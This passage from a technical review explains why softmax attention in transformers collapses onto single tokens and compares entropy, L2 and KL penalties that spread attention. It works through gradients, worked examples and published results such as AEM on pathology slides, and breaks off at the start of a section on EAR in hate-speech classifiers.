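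The theorems cover a much simpler situation than any of these models. They assume the gradient always points along one fixed direction, and that the logits and values are free parameters. In a transformer, both depend on the same token vectors, and changing a value matrix changes every token's value. Gradient flow also leaves out random batches and optimisers that adapt their step sizes. Attention still concentrated in regression experiments where the gradient's direction varied, but the proofs do not cover that case.

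### Max-margin token selection

Related theoretical work keeps the input tokens and examines which of them attention selects. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a model close to attention pooling, in which a learned query vector $p$ gives token $t$ the logit $p^\top k_t$, where $k_t$ is the token's key. The values stay fixed, so each token's support for the correct label is also fixed, as in the corner argument.

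Under certain conditions, gradient descent makes $p$ grow without limit while its direction settles. The direction is the solution of a max-margin problem:

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^\top (k_{\text{selected}} - k_t) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other token } t.$$

The constraint applies to every training input at once. Of all directions that give the selected tokens the highest scores, the solution is the one that maximises the smallest gap between a selected token's score and the next-highest score in the same input.

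In one of the paper's examples, three tokens have keys (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.1, 1), and the third token is the best. The solution for the query vector is roughly $p = (-0.10, 0.99)$, which puts the best token's logit 1.0 and 1.1 above the other two and gives it a weight of 0.59. Making the vector five times as long without changing its direction raises that weight to 0.99. Lengthening the query vector is therefore enough to make attention collapse. Because softmax is exponential, this happens even with a linear loss.

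Gradient descent is guaranteed to find the best token from any starting point only when there is a single training input and all its other tokens are equally bad. With more inputs, the query vector has to start out long enough and close to a suitable direction. Even then, it may settle on a token that is better than its nearest competitors but not the best in the input.

To analyse values and attention trained together, Tarzanagh and colleagues follow the best solutions under limits on parameter size as those limits loosen. They do not prove anything about gradient descent in this setting. They also assume that mixing in other tokens always makes the classes harder to separate, which rules out the cases where a mixture is best.

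To check this in practice, they trained a vision transformer for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The attention map, averaged over the 12 heads of a layer, became sparser as the query-key matrix grew. The theory predicts this, but many other things also change over 400 epochs.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, also train the token vectors, which removes the need to start near the solution. A single gradient step moves each token's vector along the output direction in proportion to how much more often the token appears with one label than with the other. The researchers then hold the token vectors fixed and train the query vector to convergence. If its direction settles, it selects every token that appears with only one label, again with the largest margin, but it may also select some irrelevant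 tokens unless a further condition holds.

This proof assumes that each text contains exactly one informative token and that all the others are equally common under both labels, so attending only to that token is the right choice. In a film or restaurant review, however, many words may reveal the tone. When Wu and colleagues trained all parameters on reviews from IMDB and Yelp, words that occurred mainly in positive or mainly in negative reviews received the highest logits. This supports the theory's predicted ranking of words, but it doesn't show that nearly all the attention in each review went to one word.

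### How wide logits lead to collapse

Attention can collapse onto one token only if the logits differ by enough, whatever causes the difference. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) shows that for one of $N$ tokens to hold a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the largest and smallest logits must differ by at least $\log\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$. For a weight of 0.99 among 200 tokens, the minimum difference is about 9.9.

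*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) describes the same relationship through the variance of the logits. Hong and Lee drew random logits for 200 tokens from a normal distribution and computed the entropy for four different standard deviations. For comparison, they repeated this with a ReLU kernel, which uses no exponential. It sets negative components of the query and key to zero and divides each resulting dot product by the sum of them all. The maximum entropy for 200 tokens is 5.3 nats.

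| Standard deviation of logits | Softmax entropy | Effective number of tokens, $\exp(H)$ | ReLU kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 134 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 40 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

Each entropy comes from one query, and the softmax value in the last row is unusually low. With a standard deviation of 8, the two largest of 200 logits differ by about 3 on average, which would leave the runner-up around 5% of the weight. The trend itself is not in doubt. For small standard deviations $\sigma$, Hong and Lee show that the expected entropy is approximately

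$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{2N}\,\sigma^2,$$

and they prove that it keeps falling as $\sigma$ grows. The ReLU kernel is unaffected because multiplying all the dot products by the same number changes nothing after the division. The price is that its attention stays close to uniform in these draws, whereas a head that copies a token needs sharp attention.

This result explains why softmax attention collapses once the logits are far apart, but not why training drives them apart. The corner argument, the feedback loop and max-margin selection can each explain why training does this.

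### From collapse to exploding gradients

Hong and Lee also connect collapse to unstable training. They put the attention distributions of all $N$ queries into a matrix $P$ and take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The norm is 1 if every query attends uniformly and $\sqrt N$ if every query puts all its weight on one token. L2 regularisation of attention penalises the square of this norm. The norm also appears in an upper bound on how strongly a layer's output responds to its input, so a larger norm allows larger gradients.

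In a LLaMA-style language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 10,000 steps with plain softmax, entropy fell steadily while the norm of $P$ and the gradients grew. The loss ended higher than with the ReLU kernel or with QK-LayerNorm, which keeps softmax but normalises each query and key before the dot product. A much smaller model with five attention layers failed more abruptly. Entropy fell to zero early in training, and the gradients exploded and the loss spiked at the same step. This model had no other components, so attention alone can produce the failure.

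The proposed cause is less certain than the sequence of events. An upper bound limits how large the gradients can be, but raising it does not force them to grow. The norm of $P$ can rise by a factor of at most 4.5 in the small model, which reads 20 tokens, and about 28 in the large one, which reads 768. The bound's second term, which depends on how strongly the logits respond to the input, may account for much of the explosion. Collapse also weakens one part of the gradient. In the logit equation of Varre and colleagues, the term $a_i(u_i - \bar u)$ tends to zero for every token as one weight approaches 1 (as long as the supports stay bounded), so the logits almost stop changing.

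To compare attention functions, Hong and Lee trained the small model at many learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, with five runs at each. They measured learning-rate sensitivity as the average gap between the final loss and the best loss achieved at any rate, capping each final loss at its value before training. A lower number means more learning rates work well.

| Attention function | Learning-rate sensitivity |
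|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 |
| Window softmax (each query sees only nearby tokens) | 2.20 |
| σReparam (softmax with rescaled weight matrices) | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| QK-LayerNorm | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

The sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels replace ReLU with other functions that keep the weights non-negative. Both kept entropy high during training, but their scores are closer to softmax's than to the ReLU kernel's, so high entropy is not enough to make a model tolerant of different learning rates. QK-LayerNorm still uses softmax and did nearly as well as the best method, which suggests that limiting the logits can work as well as replacing the exponential. The ranking comes from one tiny model trained with plain gradient descent on a synthetic regression task, and none of the runs used an entropy or L2 penalty.

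### Which explanations conflict?

The explanations differ mainly on whether the winning token has to be more useful than the others. In the corner argument and in max-margin selection, a token wins because it supports the answer better than its competitors. In the model of Varre and colleagues, it may win because it started with a small lead. There are examples of both. In the four-group classification task, attention concentrated on one token even though any token would have worked equally well. In the bit puzzle of Baherwani and colleagues, the model could only succeed by finding a few particular tokens. A penalty that spreads attention should do little harm when any token would work, but it could prevent learning when the model needs particular ones.

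Studies also partly disagree on whether concentration only ever increases. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that learns sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Attention first focused on the most frequent tokens. The token vectors then changed in a way that weakened this focus, and small differences between the rarer tokens started a new cycle. Similar cycles appeared on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories. The order-preservation theorem of Varre and colleagues rules out such reversals, but only because its logits are free parameters that do not depend on changing token vectors.

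Hong and Lee's account is compatible with all of these because it starts where they end, but it concerns a different kind of event, the loss spike. Gradient flow can never raise the loss, so the slow concentration that Varre and colleagues describe cannot by itself produce a spike. A spike requires steps large enough to overshoot, which fits the role of high learning rates in Hong and Lee's experiments.

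Low entropy and unstable training don't always go together. Using an approximation to softmax, Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) found in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* that attention concentrates on few tokens when the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix have a small variance and a nonzero mean. According to their analysis, a small variance also helps prevent entropy collapse, so attention can be selective without collapsing. Training can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with attention. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that, in models with 540 million parameters, attention logits were much larger in runs that diverged because of a high learning rate than in those that diverged because of noisy data.

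## How do entropy and L2 penalties spread attention?

A spreading penalty is an extra term in the training loss that is smallest when attention is uniform and largest when one token has all the weight. The penalty strength λ sets how much task loss the model will accept in exchange for more even weights. For a single attention distribution, the entropy and L2 versions are

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i a_i \log a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i a_i^2.$$

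The first sum is the negative of the attention entropy $H$, so lowering it raises entropy. The second is the sum of squared weights.

### The pull on each logit

Training changes the weights only through the logits. For any penalty $R$, the chain rule through softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_k} = a_k\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_k} - \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_i}\right).$$

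The inner derivatives are $\log a_i + 1$ for the entropy penalty and $2a_i$ for the L2 penalty. Substituting them gives the gradients, before multiplication by λ:

$$\text{entropy: } a_k(\log a_k + H) \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } 2a_k\Big(a_k - \sum_i a_i^2\Big)$$

Gradient descent lowers a logit when its gradient is positive, which happens when $a_k$ is greater than $\exp(-H)$ for the entropy penalty and greater than $\sum_i a_i^2$ for L2. Each threshold is one divided by the corresponding effective number of tokens. With weights of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the threshold is 0.39 for entropy and 0.52 for L2, so both penalties lower the first logit and raise the other three. The gradient on the first logit is 0.41 for entropy and 0.25 for L2.

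### Why it is easier to prevent collapse than to reverse it

Both gradients are zero when attention is uniform, where the penalties are smallest, and at full collapse, where the penalties are largest. At full collapse, the token with $a_k = 1$ has zero gradient because $\log a_k$ and $H$ are both zero and $a_k$ equals $\sum_i a_i^2$. Every other token has zero gradient because the factor $a_k$ in front is zero.

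With two tokens and weights of $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, the gradients on the first logit are

$$\text{entropy: } \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

For small ε, the entropy gradient is about $\tfrac12 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ times the L2 gradient. This ratio grows slowly as ε falls, while both gradients shrink roughly in proportion to ε.

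| Weight on the first token | Entropy gradient | L2 gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.0455 | 0.0194 | 2.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00092 | 0.00020 | 4.6 |

The entropy pull is strongest when the top weight is about 0.82, and the L2 pull when it is about 0.79. Above those points, the pull weakens as attention becomes more concentrated, making recovery harder. With λ at 0.1, a step size of 1 and no task loss, lowering the top weight from 0.99 to 0.9 takes about 130 steps with the entropy penalty and 250 with L2. Starting from 0.9999, it takes about 6,200 steps with entropy and 25,000 with L2. Optimisers that rescale small gradients, such as Adam, would reduce these step counts, but a penalty still works much better if it is applied before attention collapses.

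### Divergence from uniform attention

Some papers describe the entropy penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For attention $a$ and the uniform distribution $u$ over $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, u) = \sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{1/n} = \log n - H(a).$$

For a fixed number of tokens, this is negative entropy plus a constant, so it has exactly the same gradients as the entropy penalty.

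KL divergence is not symmetric, however, and exchanging the two distributions gives a different penalty:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, a) = -\log n - \frac1n\sum_i \log a_i.$$

Its gradient on a logit is $a_k - 1/n$, which does not vanish at collapse. In the two-token example, this penalty lowers the top weight from 0.9999 to 0.9 in about 70 steps. But it becomes infinite if any token has zero weight, and it keeps raising every weight below $1/n$, including those of hundreds of irrelevant tokens in a long text. A paper that reports "KL to uniform" therefore needs to state the order of the two distributions.

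### Where the penalty and the task balance

When each token's support $u_i$ for the correct answer is fixed and the task loss is linear, the loss with an entropy penalty is $-\sum_i a_i u_i + \lambda \sum_i a_i \log a_i$. Without the penalty, the minimum puts all the weight on the token with the most support. With it, setting the gradients to zero gives

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\lambda)},$$

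which is a softmax of the supports with temperature λ (the temperature divides the inputs before softmax exponentiates them). Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, prove that this minimum is unique. They also show that any other distribution $a$ has a loss higher by exactly λ times the KL divergence from $a$ to the softmax solution.

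For the L2 penalty, completing the square turns the loss into $\lambda \sum_i \left(a_i - \frac{u_i}{2\lambda}\right)^2$ plus a constant. The minimum is therefore the valid attention distribution closest to the vector $u/(2\lambda)$, in other words its projection onto the simplex:

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_i}{2\lambda} - \tau\right),$$

where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, derive both solutions from one general formula. They halve the squared term, so their regularisation strength equals 2λ here.

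For supports of (2, 1, 0) and λ = 1, the entropy penalty gives softmax(2, 1, 0), or about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). For the L2 penalty, dividing the supports by 2 gives (1, 0.5, 0). Subtracting τ = 0.25 gives (0.75, 0.25, −0.25), and setting the negative number to zero gives (0.75, 0.25, 0).

| λ | Entropy penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
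| 2 | (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) | (0.58, 0.33, 0.08) |
| 5 | (0.40, 0.33, 0.27) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) |

At λ = 0.5, the L2 penalty does not prevent collapse. Under a linear loss, full collapse is still optimal whenever the leading token's support exceeds the next token's by at least 2λ. The entropy penalty has no such threshold. Near collapse, the task's push on the logits also shrinks in proportion to ε, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the penalty's pull to the task's push. As attention approaches collapse, this ratio levels off for L2 but keeps growing for entropy, by the same logarithmic factor as before.

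A model with softmax attention can only approach the ideal solution's exact zeros, because softmax never outputs a zero. Niculae and Blondel replace softmax with the projection, applied to the logits. With their strength set to 1, this is an existing function called sparsemax. The same squared term appears in papers on spreading attention and in papers on making it sparse because it spreads the weights compared with no regularisation, but can remove tokens altogether compared with softmax.

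Softmax attention already solves the entropy problem, with the logits as supports and λ = 1. Attention can still collapse, because training can widen the gaps between logits without limit. Adding a penalty to the loss discourages this by raising the loss when attention concentrates.

### When the values also learn

With fixed, unequal supports, no finite λ makes uniform attention exactly optimal. The answer changes in the model of Varre and colleagues, where values and logits train together. The task loss there depends only on the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$. If every value vector equals the desired output, the model produces that output with any attention distribution. Uniform attention then costs nothing in task loss and has the lowest possible penalty, so any λ above zero makes it optimal, for both penalties. (Logistic loss has no lowest point, but uniform attention can bring it as close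 to zero as any other distribution.)

As long as the logits stay finite, training can stop only when the weights are equal. The values stop changing only when the task gradient is zero, and then the penalty alone moves the logits until the weights are equal. In the earlier two-token example, with supports of 1 and 0 and equal logits at the start, an entropy penalty with λ = 0.1 lets the weight on token 1 rise to about 0.76 after about 25 steps. The weight then falls, because the task gradient shrinks as the loss falls while λ stays the same, and after 500 steps it is below 0.55. Without the penalty, the weight reaches 0.9 after about 50 steps and keeps rising.

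This argument assumes that every token can carry the answer, so it fails when few tokens are informative. Suppose one token out of 101 carries a signal of size 1, and each of the others adds independent noise with variance 1. Uniform attention shrinks the signal to 1/101, while the combined noise has a standard deviation of 10/101, ten times as large. Scaling up the values would not help, because it would amplify signal and noise equally.

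Broad attention can still work if the value matrix can map useless tokens to small value vectors based on their content. This is impossible when the useful token depends on the query. In a copying task, each token is relevant to some queries and irrelevant to the rest, and uniform attention gives every query the same average. Attention therefore stays concentrated when λ is small, and a λ large enough to spread it causes errors.

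### The opposite sign

Reversing the sign of either term makes it sharpen attention, and early work on attention entropy used that sign. Liu, Chuang and Lee (2016), in *Attention-Based Memory Selection Recurrent Network for Language Modeling*, added attention over all earlier states to a recurrent language model. They reasoned that only a few earlier words help to predict the next one, so they added λ times the entropy to the loss. Perplexity improved from 133.4 to 131.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus, but worsened from 92.5 to 99.8 on telephone conversations and from 86.9 to 88.3 on Chinese news. They concluded that the assumption of sparse attention was probably not very accurate.

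CARE, a method from Li, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity*, was also meant to sharpen attention. Its rationale is that widely spread attention averages many hidden states together, which pulls a model's text towards common words. Li and colleagues set out to lower the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with an adjustable order $\alpha > 1$. But the term they add to the loss is

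$$\sum_t \frac{\alpha(t+1)}{t(\alpha-1)} \sum_i |s_{t,i}|,$$

where $s_{t,i}$ are the logits of the query at position $t$. This term is zero when every logit is zero, which means uniform attention. On its own, it can narrow the gaps between logits but never widen them.

The proof that the term lowers entropy shows only that the Rényi entropy is at most the term plus $\log t$. No distribution over $t$ tokens can have entropy above $\log t$, so this bound holds for any logits, and lowering the bound does not force entropy down.

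CARE made generated text more varied, but it also masks random tokens before softmax during training. On Yelp reviews, 27.6% of word sequences were distinct for a plain GPT-2 model and 30.8% for CARE. With the penalty but ordinary dropout instead of masking, the share was only 17.1%, so the masking seems essential to the gain. Another model, which penalised high entropy directly, raised the share from 25.7% to 27.2% on short stories but lowered it from 27.6% to 26.3% on Yelp.

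EAR, by Attanasio and colleagues, and AEM, a method for pathology slides, both use the sign that spreads attention. Papers that spread attention and papers that sharpen it both use the phrase "entropy regularisation", so a reader can't tell the direction from the name. They can find it by evaluating the added term at uniform attention and at full collapse, because the penalty pushes attention towards whichever gives the lower value. The term $\lambda\sum_i a_i \log a_i$ is $-\lambda\log n$ at uniform attention and 0 at collapse, so it spreads attention. The term $\lambda H$ has the opposite sign, with values $\lambda\log n$ and 0, so it sharpens attention.

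### Penalties with a target

A penalty can also aim for a chosen entropy. Lam (2026), in *Energy-Entropy Regularization*, trained a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token that followed it. One term in the loss is

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_q(a_t) - \eta\right|, \qquad S_q(a) = \frac{1 - \sum_i a_i^q}{q-1},$$

where $a_t$ is the attention distribution of query $t$, $T$ is the number of queries and η is the target. $S_q$ is the Tsallis entropy, which approaches ordinary entropy as $q$ approaches 1. At $q = 2$ it equals $1 - \sum_i a_i^2$, so the entropy and L2 penalties belong to the same family.

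The term spreads attention when average entropy is below the target η and sharpens it when average entropy is above η. In principle, this could prevent collapse without making attention uniform. But the target applies only to the average over queries, so some queries can collapse while others stay broad. The gradient for a fully collapsed query is also still zero.

Lam's experiments used $q = 1.5$ and an entropy target of η = 0. Entropy is never negative, so with this target the term is an ordinary penalty on entropy, which sharpens attention. However, the condition in Lam's stability theorem for the repeated layer to settle is easier to meet when entropy is high. The model has one head and only eight dimensions. It trained on sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, and its accuracy on sequences of 1,000 tokens jumped from 33.5% to 79.2% around epoch 500. It is unclear how much the entropy term contributed,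 because the loss contained two other new terms, one of which also rewards a large top weight.

### Weight decay and penalties on whole matrices

An L2 penalty on attention weights differs from weight decay, which penalises the squares of a model's parameters. Weight decay on the query and key matrices can flatten attention indirectly, because halving both matrices divides every logit by four. Weight decay on the value matrix can sharpen attention.

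In the model of Varre and colleagues, the smallest value vectors that produce an output β with attention $a$ have a total squared size of $\|\beta\|^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$. This equals $n\|\beta\|^2$ when attention is uniform and $\|\beta\|^2$ when it collapses onto one token, so weight decay on the values favours collapse. If the decay has strength μ and the output is fixed, the L2 penalty makes uniform attention optimal only when its strength λ is at least $\mu n^2\|\beta\|^2$. With μ = 0.01 and an output of length 1, this threshold is 0.16 for four tokens and 100 for a hundred tokens. Gu and colleagues found that weight decay encouraged attention sinks, which fits this calculation, although real value vectors are not free parameters and other causes are possible.

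Another group of penalties applies to the attention distributions of several queries together. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, generated image captions with one attention distribution over image regions per word. Maksoud, Wiliem and colleagues (2019), in *CORAL8*, who reuse the penalty, write it as

$$\sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_t a_{t,i}\Big)^2,$$

where $t$ runs over words and $i$ over regions. Because the weights for each word sum to one, this equals a constant plus the sum of the squared region totals. It is in effect an L2 penalty on how much attention each region receives over the whole caption. Each word can still attend to a single region at no cost, provided that different words choose different regions.

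In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) represented a sentence with several attention distributions, the rows of a matrix $A$. They penalised $\|AA^\top - I\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $AA^\top - I$. The diagonal entries of this difference are zero only if each row puts all its weight on one token, and the off-diagonal entries are zero only if no two rows put weight on the same token. The penalty therefore sharpens each distribution and reduces the overlap between them.

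The differences are easy to see with three queries and three tokens:

| Attention pattern | Mean $\sum_i a_i\log a_i$ | Mean $\sum_i a_i^2$ | Xu penalty | Lin penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every query uniform | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Every query (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.95 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.10 |
| Each query on a different token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every query on the first token | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

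Only the whole-matrix penalties distinguish copying, where each query attends to a different token, from an extreme sink.

Maksoud and colleagues combined the Xu penalty with two terms that discourage uniform attention, in a system that wrote medical reports from eight images of a kidney biopsy. They were concerned that the model could bypass the attention mechanism by giving every image the same weight. One added term rewards a large top weight for each word, and the other rewards weights that change from word to word. The BLEU-4 score was 0.23 with all three terms and 0.20 with none. Removing any single term lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.19, below the score with none. With only 30 test cases, these differences are weak evidence for any particular term, but the combination shows that a model can spread attention over a whole report while sharpening it for each word.

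### Heads, padding, length and layers

In a transformer, the total penalty has to combine many attention distributions, and the way it does so can change what the penalty rewards. If it averages the heads first, the gradient of the entropy penalty on token $k$'s logit in head $h$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\,a^h_k\Big(\log \bar a_k - \sum_i a^h_i \log \bar a_i\Big),$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $\bar a$ is their average distribution. The bracket compares tokens by the attention they get from all the heads together. The penalty therefore moves a head away from tokens that other heads already favour, and does not require that head to be broad.

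In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) show how far the two measures can diverge, using no entropy penalty. They picked a random box in each training image and found which five of the last layer's 16 heads had the most attention inside it. They then switched off the other heads and trained the output to match that of a second network that saw only the contents of the box. Another loss did the same for the area outside the box. Different heads came to specialise in different parts of the image.

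| Normalised entropy | Standard training | With both focusing losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Head-averaged attention | 0.927 | 0.917 |

For an image of 196 patches, the mean spread of attention over heads fell from the equivalent of about 106 equally weighted patches to about 52. The spread of the averaged map hardly changed, going from 133 to 126. A spreading penalty on each head would therefore have opposed this specialisation, while a penalty on the averaged map would hardly have changed. The specialised model was better at separating objects from the background without further training, with an overlap score of 67.3% compared with 63.7%. A linear classifier trained on its features was slightly less accurate, at 81.8% compared with 82.6%.

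Programs pad short texts with empty tokens so that every text in a batch has the same length. The penalty should exclude these tokens, or it will reward the model for attending to them. If the model already gives them zero weight, the code must treat $0 \log 0$ as zero and normalise entropy by the log of the number of real tokens. For a text of 10 real tokens padded to 128, uniform attention over the real tokens has a normalised entropy of 1, but dividing by $\log 128$ gives 0.47. In models that read from left to right, the first query can attend only to its own token, so its normalised entropy would be zero divided by zero.

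The entropy penalty also has a stronger effect in longer texts. If one token has a weight of 0.7 and three others share the rest equally, the entropy gradient on its logit is 0.41. If 511 others share the rest, the gradient is 1.49. Dividing the penalty by $\log n$ reduces these gradients to 0.29 and 0.24. The L2 gradients are already similar without this scaling, at 0.25 and 0.29.

Summing over queries makes the penalty depend on length in another way. Liu and colleagues summed the entropy over every word, so the maximum penalty was 45 nats for a 21-word sentence and 15 for a 10-word sentence. A mean over queries would have reduced this imbalance. The choice between a sum and a mean also matters for heads, since λ = 0.01 applied to a sum over BERT's 144 heads is as strong as λ = 1.44 applied to their mean. The same λ may therefore give penalties of quite different strength in different papers.

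The remaining choice is which layers to penalise. The published code for CARE computes its term for each head and averages over all heads and layers, with a correction for text length. A spreading penalty applied this way would push any heads whose concentration does harm to spread their attention, but it would also push copying heads and heads that switch off by attending to a sink. Penalising a single attention-pooling layer avoids this. In a deep transformer, a penalty on one late layer still affects earlier layers, because its gradient passes through the token vectors they produce.

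## What do entropy penalties do to accuracy?

Researchers have raised accuracy both by spreading attention and by sharpening it. Penalties that spread attention improved classifiers of pathology slides, which otherwise put most of their attention on a few patches. Penalties that sharpen it improved some language models and an image classifier whose attention was unusually diffuse. Several of these experiments changed something else along with the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty itself contributed.

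### AEM on pathology slides

The most detailed test of a spreading penalty comes from Zhang, Shui and colleagues (2024), in *AEM*, short for attention entropy maximisation. They took a variant of Ilse and colleagues' attention-pooling classifier, known as ABMIL, and added $\lambda \sum_i a_i \log a_i$ to its loss. A pre-trained network turns each patch into a vector and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the small pooling and classification layers. They used three datasets:

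- CAMELYON16 has 270 slides for training and validation and 130 for testing.
- CAMELYON17 has 300 slides from three hospitals for training and validation. The 200 test slides come from two other hospitals.
- LBC is a private set of 1,989 cytology slides in four classes.

The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose with all four pre-trained networks on all three datasets. Each score is an average over five runs.

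| Pre-trained network | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON17 | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (pathology images) | 0.914 → 0.951 | 0.522 → 0.638 | 0.595 → 0.664 |
| ViT-B (pathology images with text) | 0.944 → 0.949 | 0.557 → 0.673 | 0.569 → 0.602 |
| ViT-L (pathology images with text) | 0.953 → 0.967 | 0.610 → 0.676 | 0.621 → 0.683 |
| ResNet-18 (ordinary photographs) | 0.759 → 0.769 | 0.481 → 0.482 | 0.469 → 0.532 |

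Some of these gains are negligible, and AUC fell slightly in two of the twelve cases. For the three networks trained on pathology images, the penalty helped most on CAMELYON17, where the model is tested on slides from hospitals absent from its training data.

The training curves suggest that the penalty reduces overfitting. On LBC, the unpenalised model's test loss began to rise after about 20 of the 50 epochs, and its accuracy fell slightly after about 30. With the penalty, the test loss stayed lower and steadier. The scores in the table come from the epoch with the best validation result, so the unpenalised model did worse even with what was in effect early stopping.

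Too strong a penalty would turn the model into mean pooling. With the ViT-S features, mean pooling had an F1 score of only 0.577 on CAMELYON16, where a slide may contain very few tumour patches. On LBC it reached 0.559, not far below ABMIL's 0.595. In line with this, the best λ was lower on CAMELYON16 (0.005) than on LBC (0.1). On CAMELYON17 it was 0.2, the largest value in the sweep, so the true optimum may be higher.

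For a slide with 10,000 patches, uniform attention has an entropy of 9.2 nats, so going from full collapse to uniform attention lowers the loss by 0.05 when λ is 0.005 and by 1.8 when λ is 0.2. Guessing evenly among four classes gives a classification loss of 1.39, so at the higher strength, spreading attention can lower the total loss more than learning to classify can.

### Is the gain due to spreading?

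Any regulariser might help a model that overfits a few hundred slides. The AEM experiments include a partial control for this, called subsampling, which trains the model on a different random subset of each slide's patches in every epoch. It regularises the model without penalising concentrated attention. These are the AUC scores on the two harder datasets:

| Method | CAMELYON17, ViT-S | LBC, ViT-S | CAMELYON17, ViT-L | LBC, ViT-L |
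|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.853 |
| ABMIL with subsampling | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| ABMIL with AEM | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.882 |
| ABMIL with both | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.916 | 0.885 |

With ViT-S, the penalty clearly helped and subsampling did not, which is evidence that spreading attention itself is beneficial. With ViT-L, subsampling alone worked as well as the penalty, so the gain there may come from regularisation in general.

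ACMIL also spreads attention, using masking and multiple branches, so it is a natural comparison for AEM. Several researchers worked on both methods, but the main comparison in the AEM paper leaves ACMIL out. The supplementary results compare them using ViT-S and ViT-L features on all three datasets. AEM had an equal or better F1 score in all six cases, while ACMIL had a better AUC in four.

Zhang and colleagues also added the penalty to subsampling, ACMIL and DTFD-MIL. Across 18 combinations of method, features and dataset, AUC rose in 15 and stayed the same in three, while F1 rose in 15 and fell in three. With two other attention mechanisms, the penalty improved 9 of 12 results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helped less with these mechanisms because they already produce more varied attention.

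The heat maps show three slides from CAMELYON16. On each, AEM spreads attention over more of the tumour than ABMIL does, and its map matches the expert outlines better. Three selected slides cannot show how typical this is, and the paper gives no localisation score for the whole test set. AEM's developers produced all of these results.

### Which KL divergence did worse?

Zhang and colleagues report that negative entropy worked better as a penalty than the KL divergence between attention and the uniform distribution. With ViT-L features, the KL penalty raised AUC on LBC but lowered it on both CAMELYON datasets. They explain that KL divergence pulls attention towards the uniform distribution, whereas entropy has no reference distribution.

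This explanation cannot apply to $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,u)$, because it has the same gradients as negative entropy. The paper does not state which direction of the KL divergence it uses, but the results fit $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,a)$ better. Its constant pull on small weights should do the most harm on slides with few relevant patches. A different λ or a different way of averaging could also explain the gap.

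*Cluster-to-Conquer* (Sharma, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2021), an earlier pathology method, sorted each slide's patches into eight clusters of similar patches and used a KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, to discourage uneven attention within each cluster. On images of gut biopsies, accuracy in detecting coeliac disease rose from 81.6% to 83.9% in one version of the model and from 85.1% to 86.2% in another. The test set was a fifth of 413 images, so the first version classified about two more images correctly and the second about one more.

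Their other experiment shows more about what the penalty does. The model had to detect whether a group of handwritten digits contained an 8 or a 9. Without the penalty, attention favoured one of the two digits, apparently at random, whereas with it both received similar weights. All versions quickly reached high accuracy. Either digit was enough for the right answer, so spreading attention between them did not affect accuracy.

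### EAR in hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers often label a harmless sentence as hateful because it contains a word such as "Muslim" or "woman". EAR, the method of Attanasio and colleagues, penalises low attention entropy in all 12 layers of BERT so that the model attends to more of the sentence. Unlike other methods, EAR doesn't need a list of words to protect.

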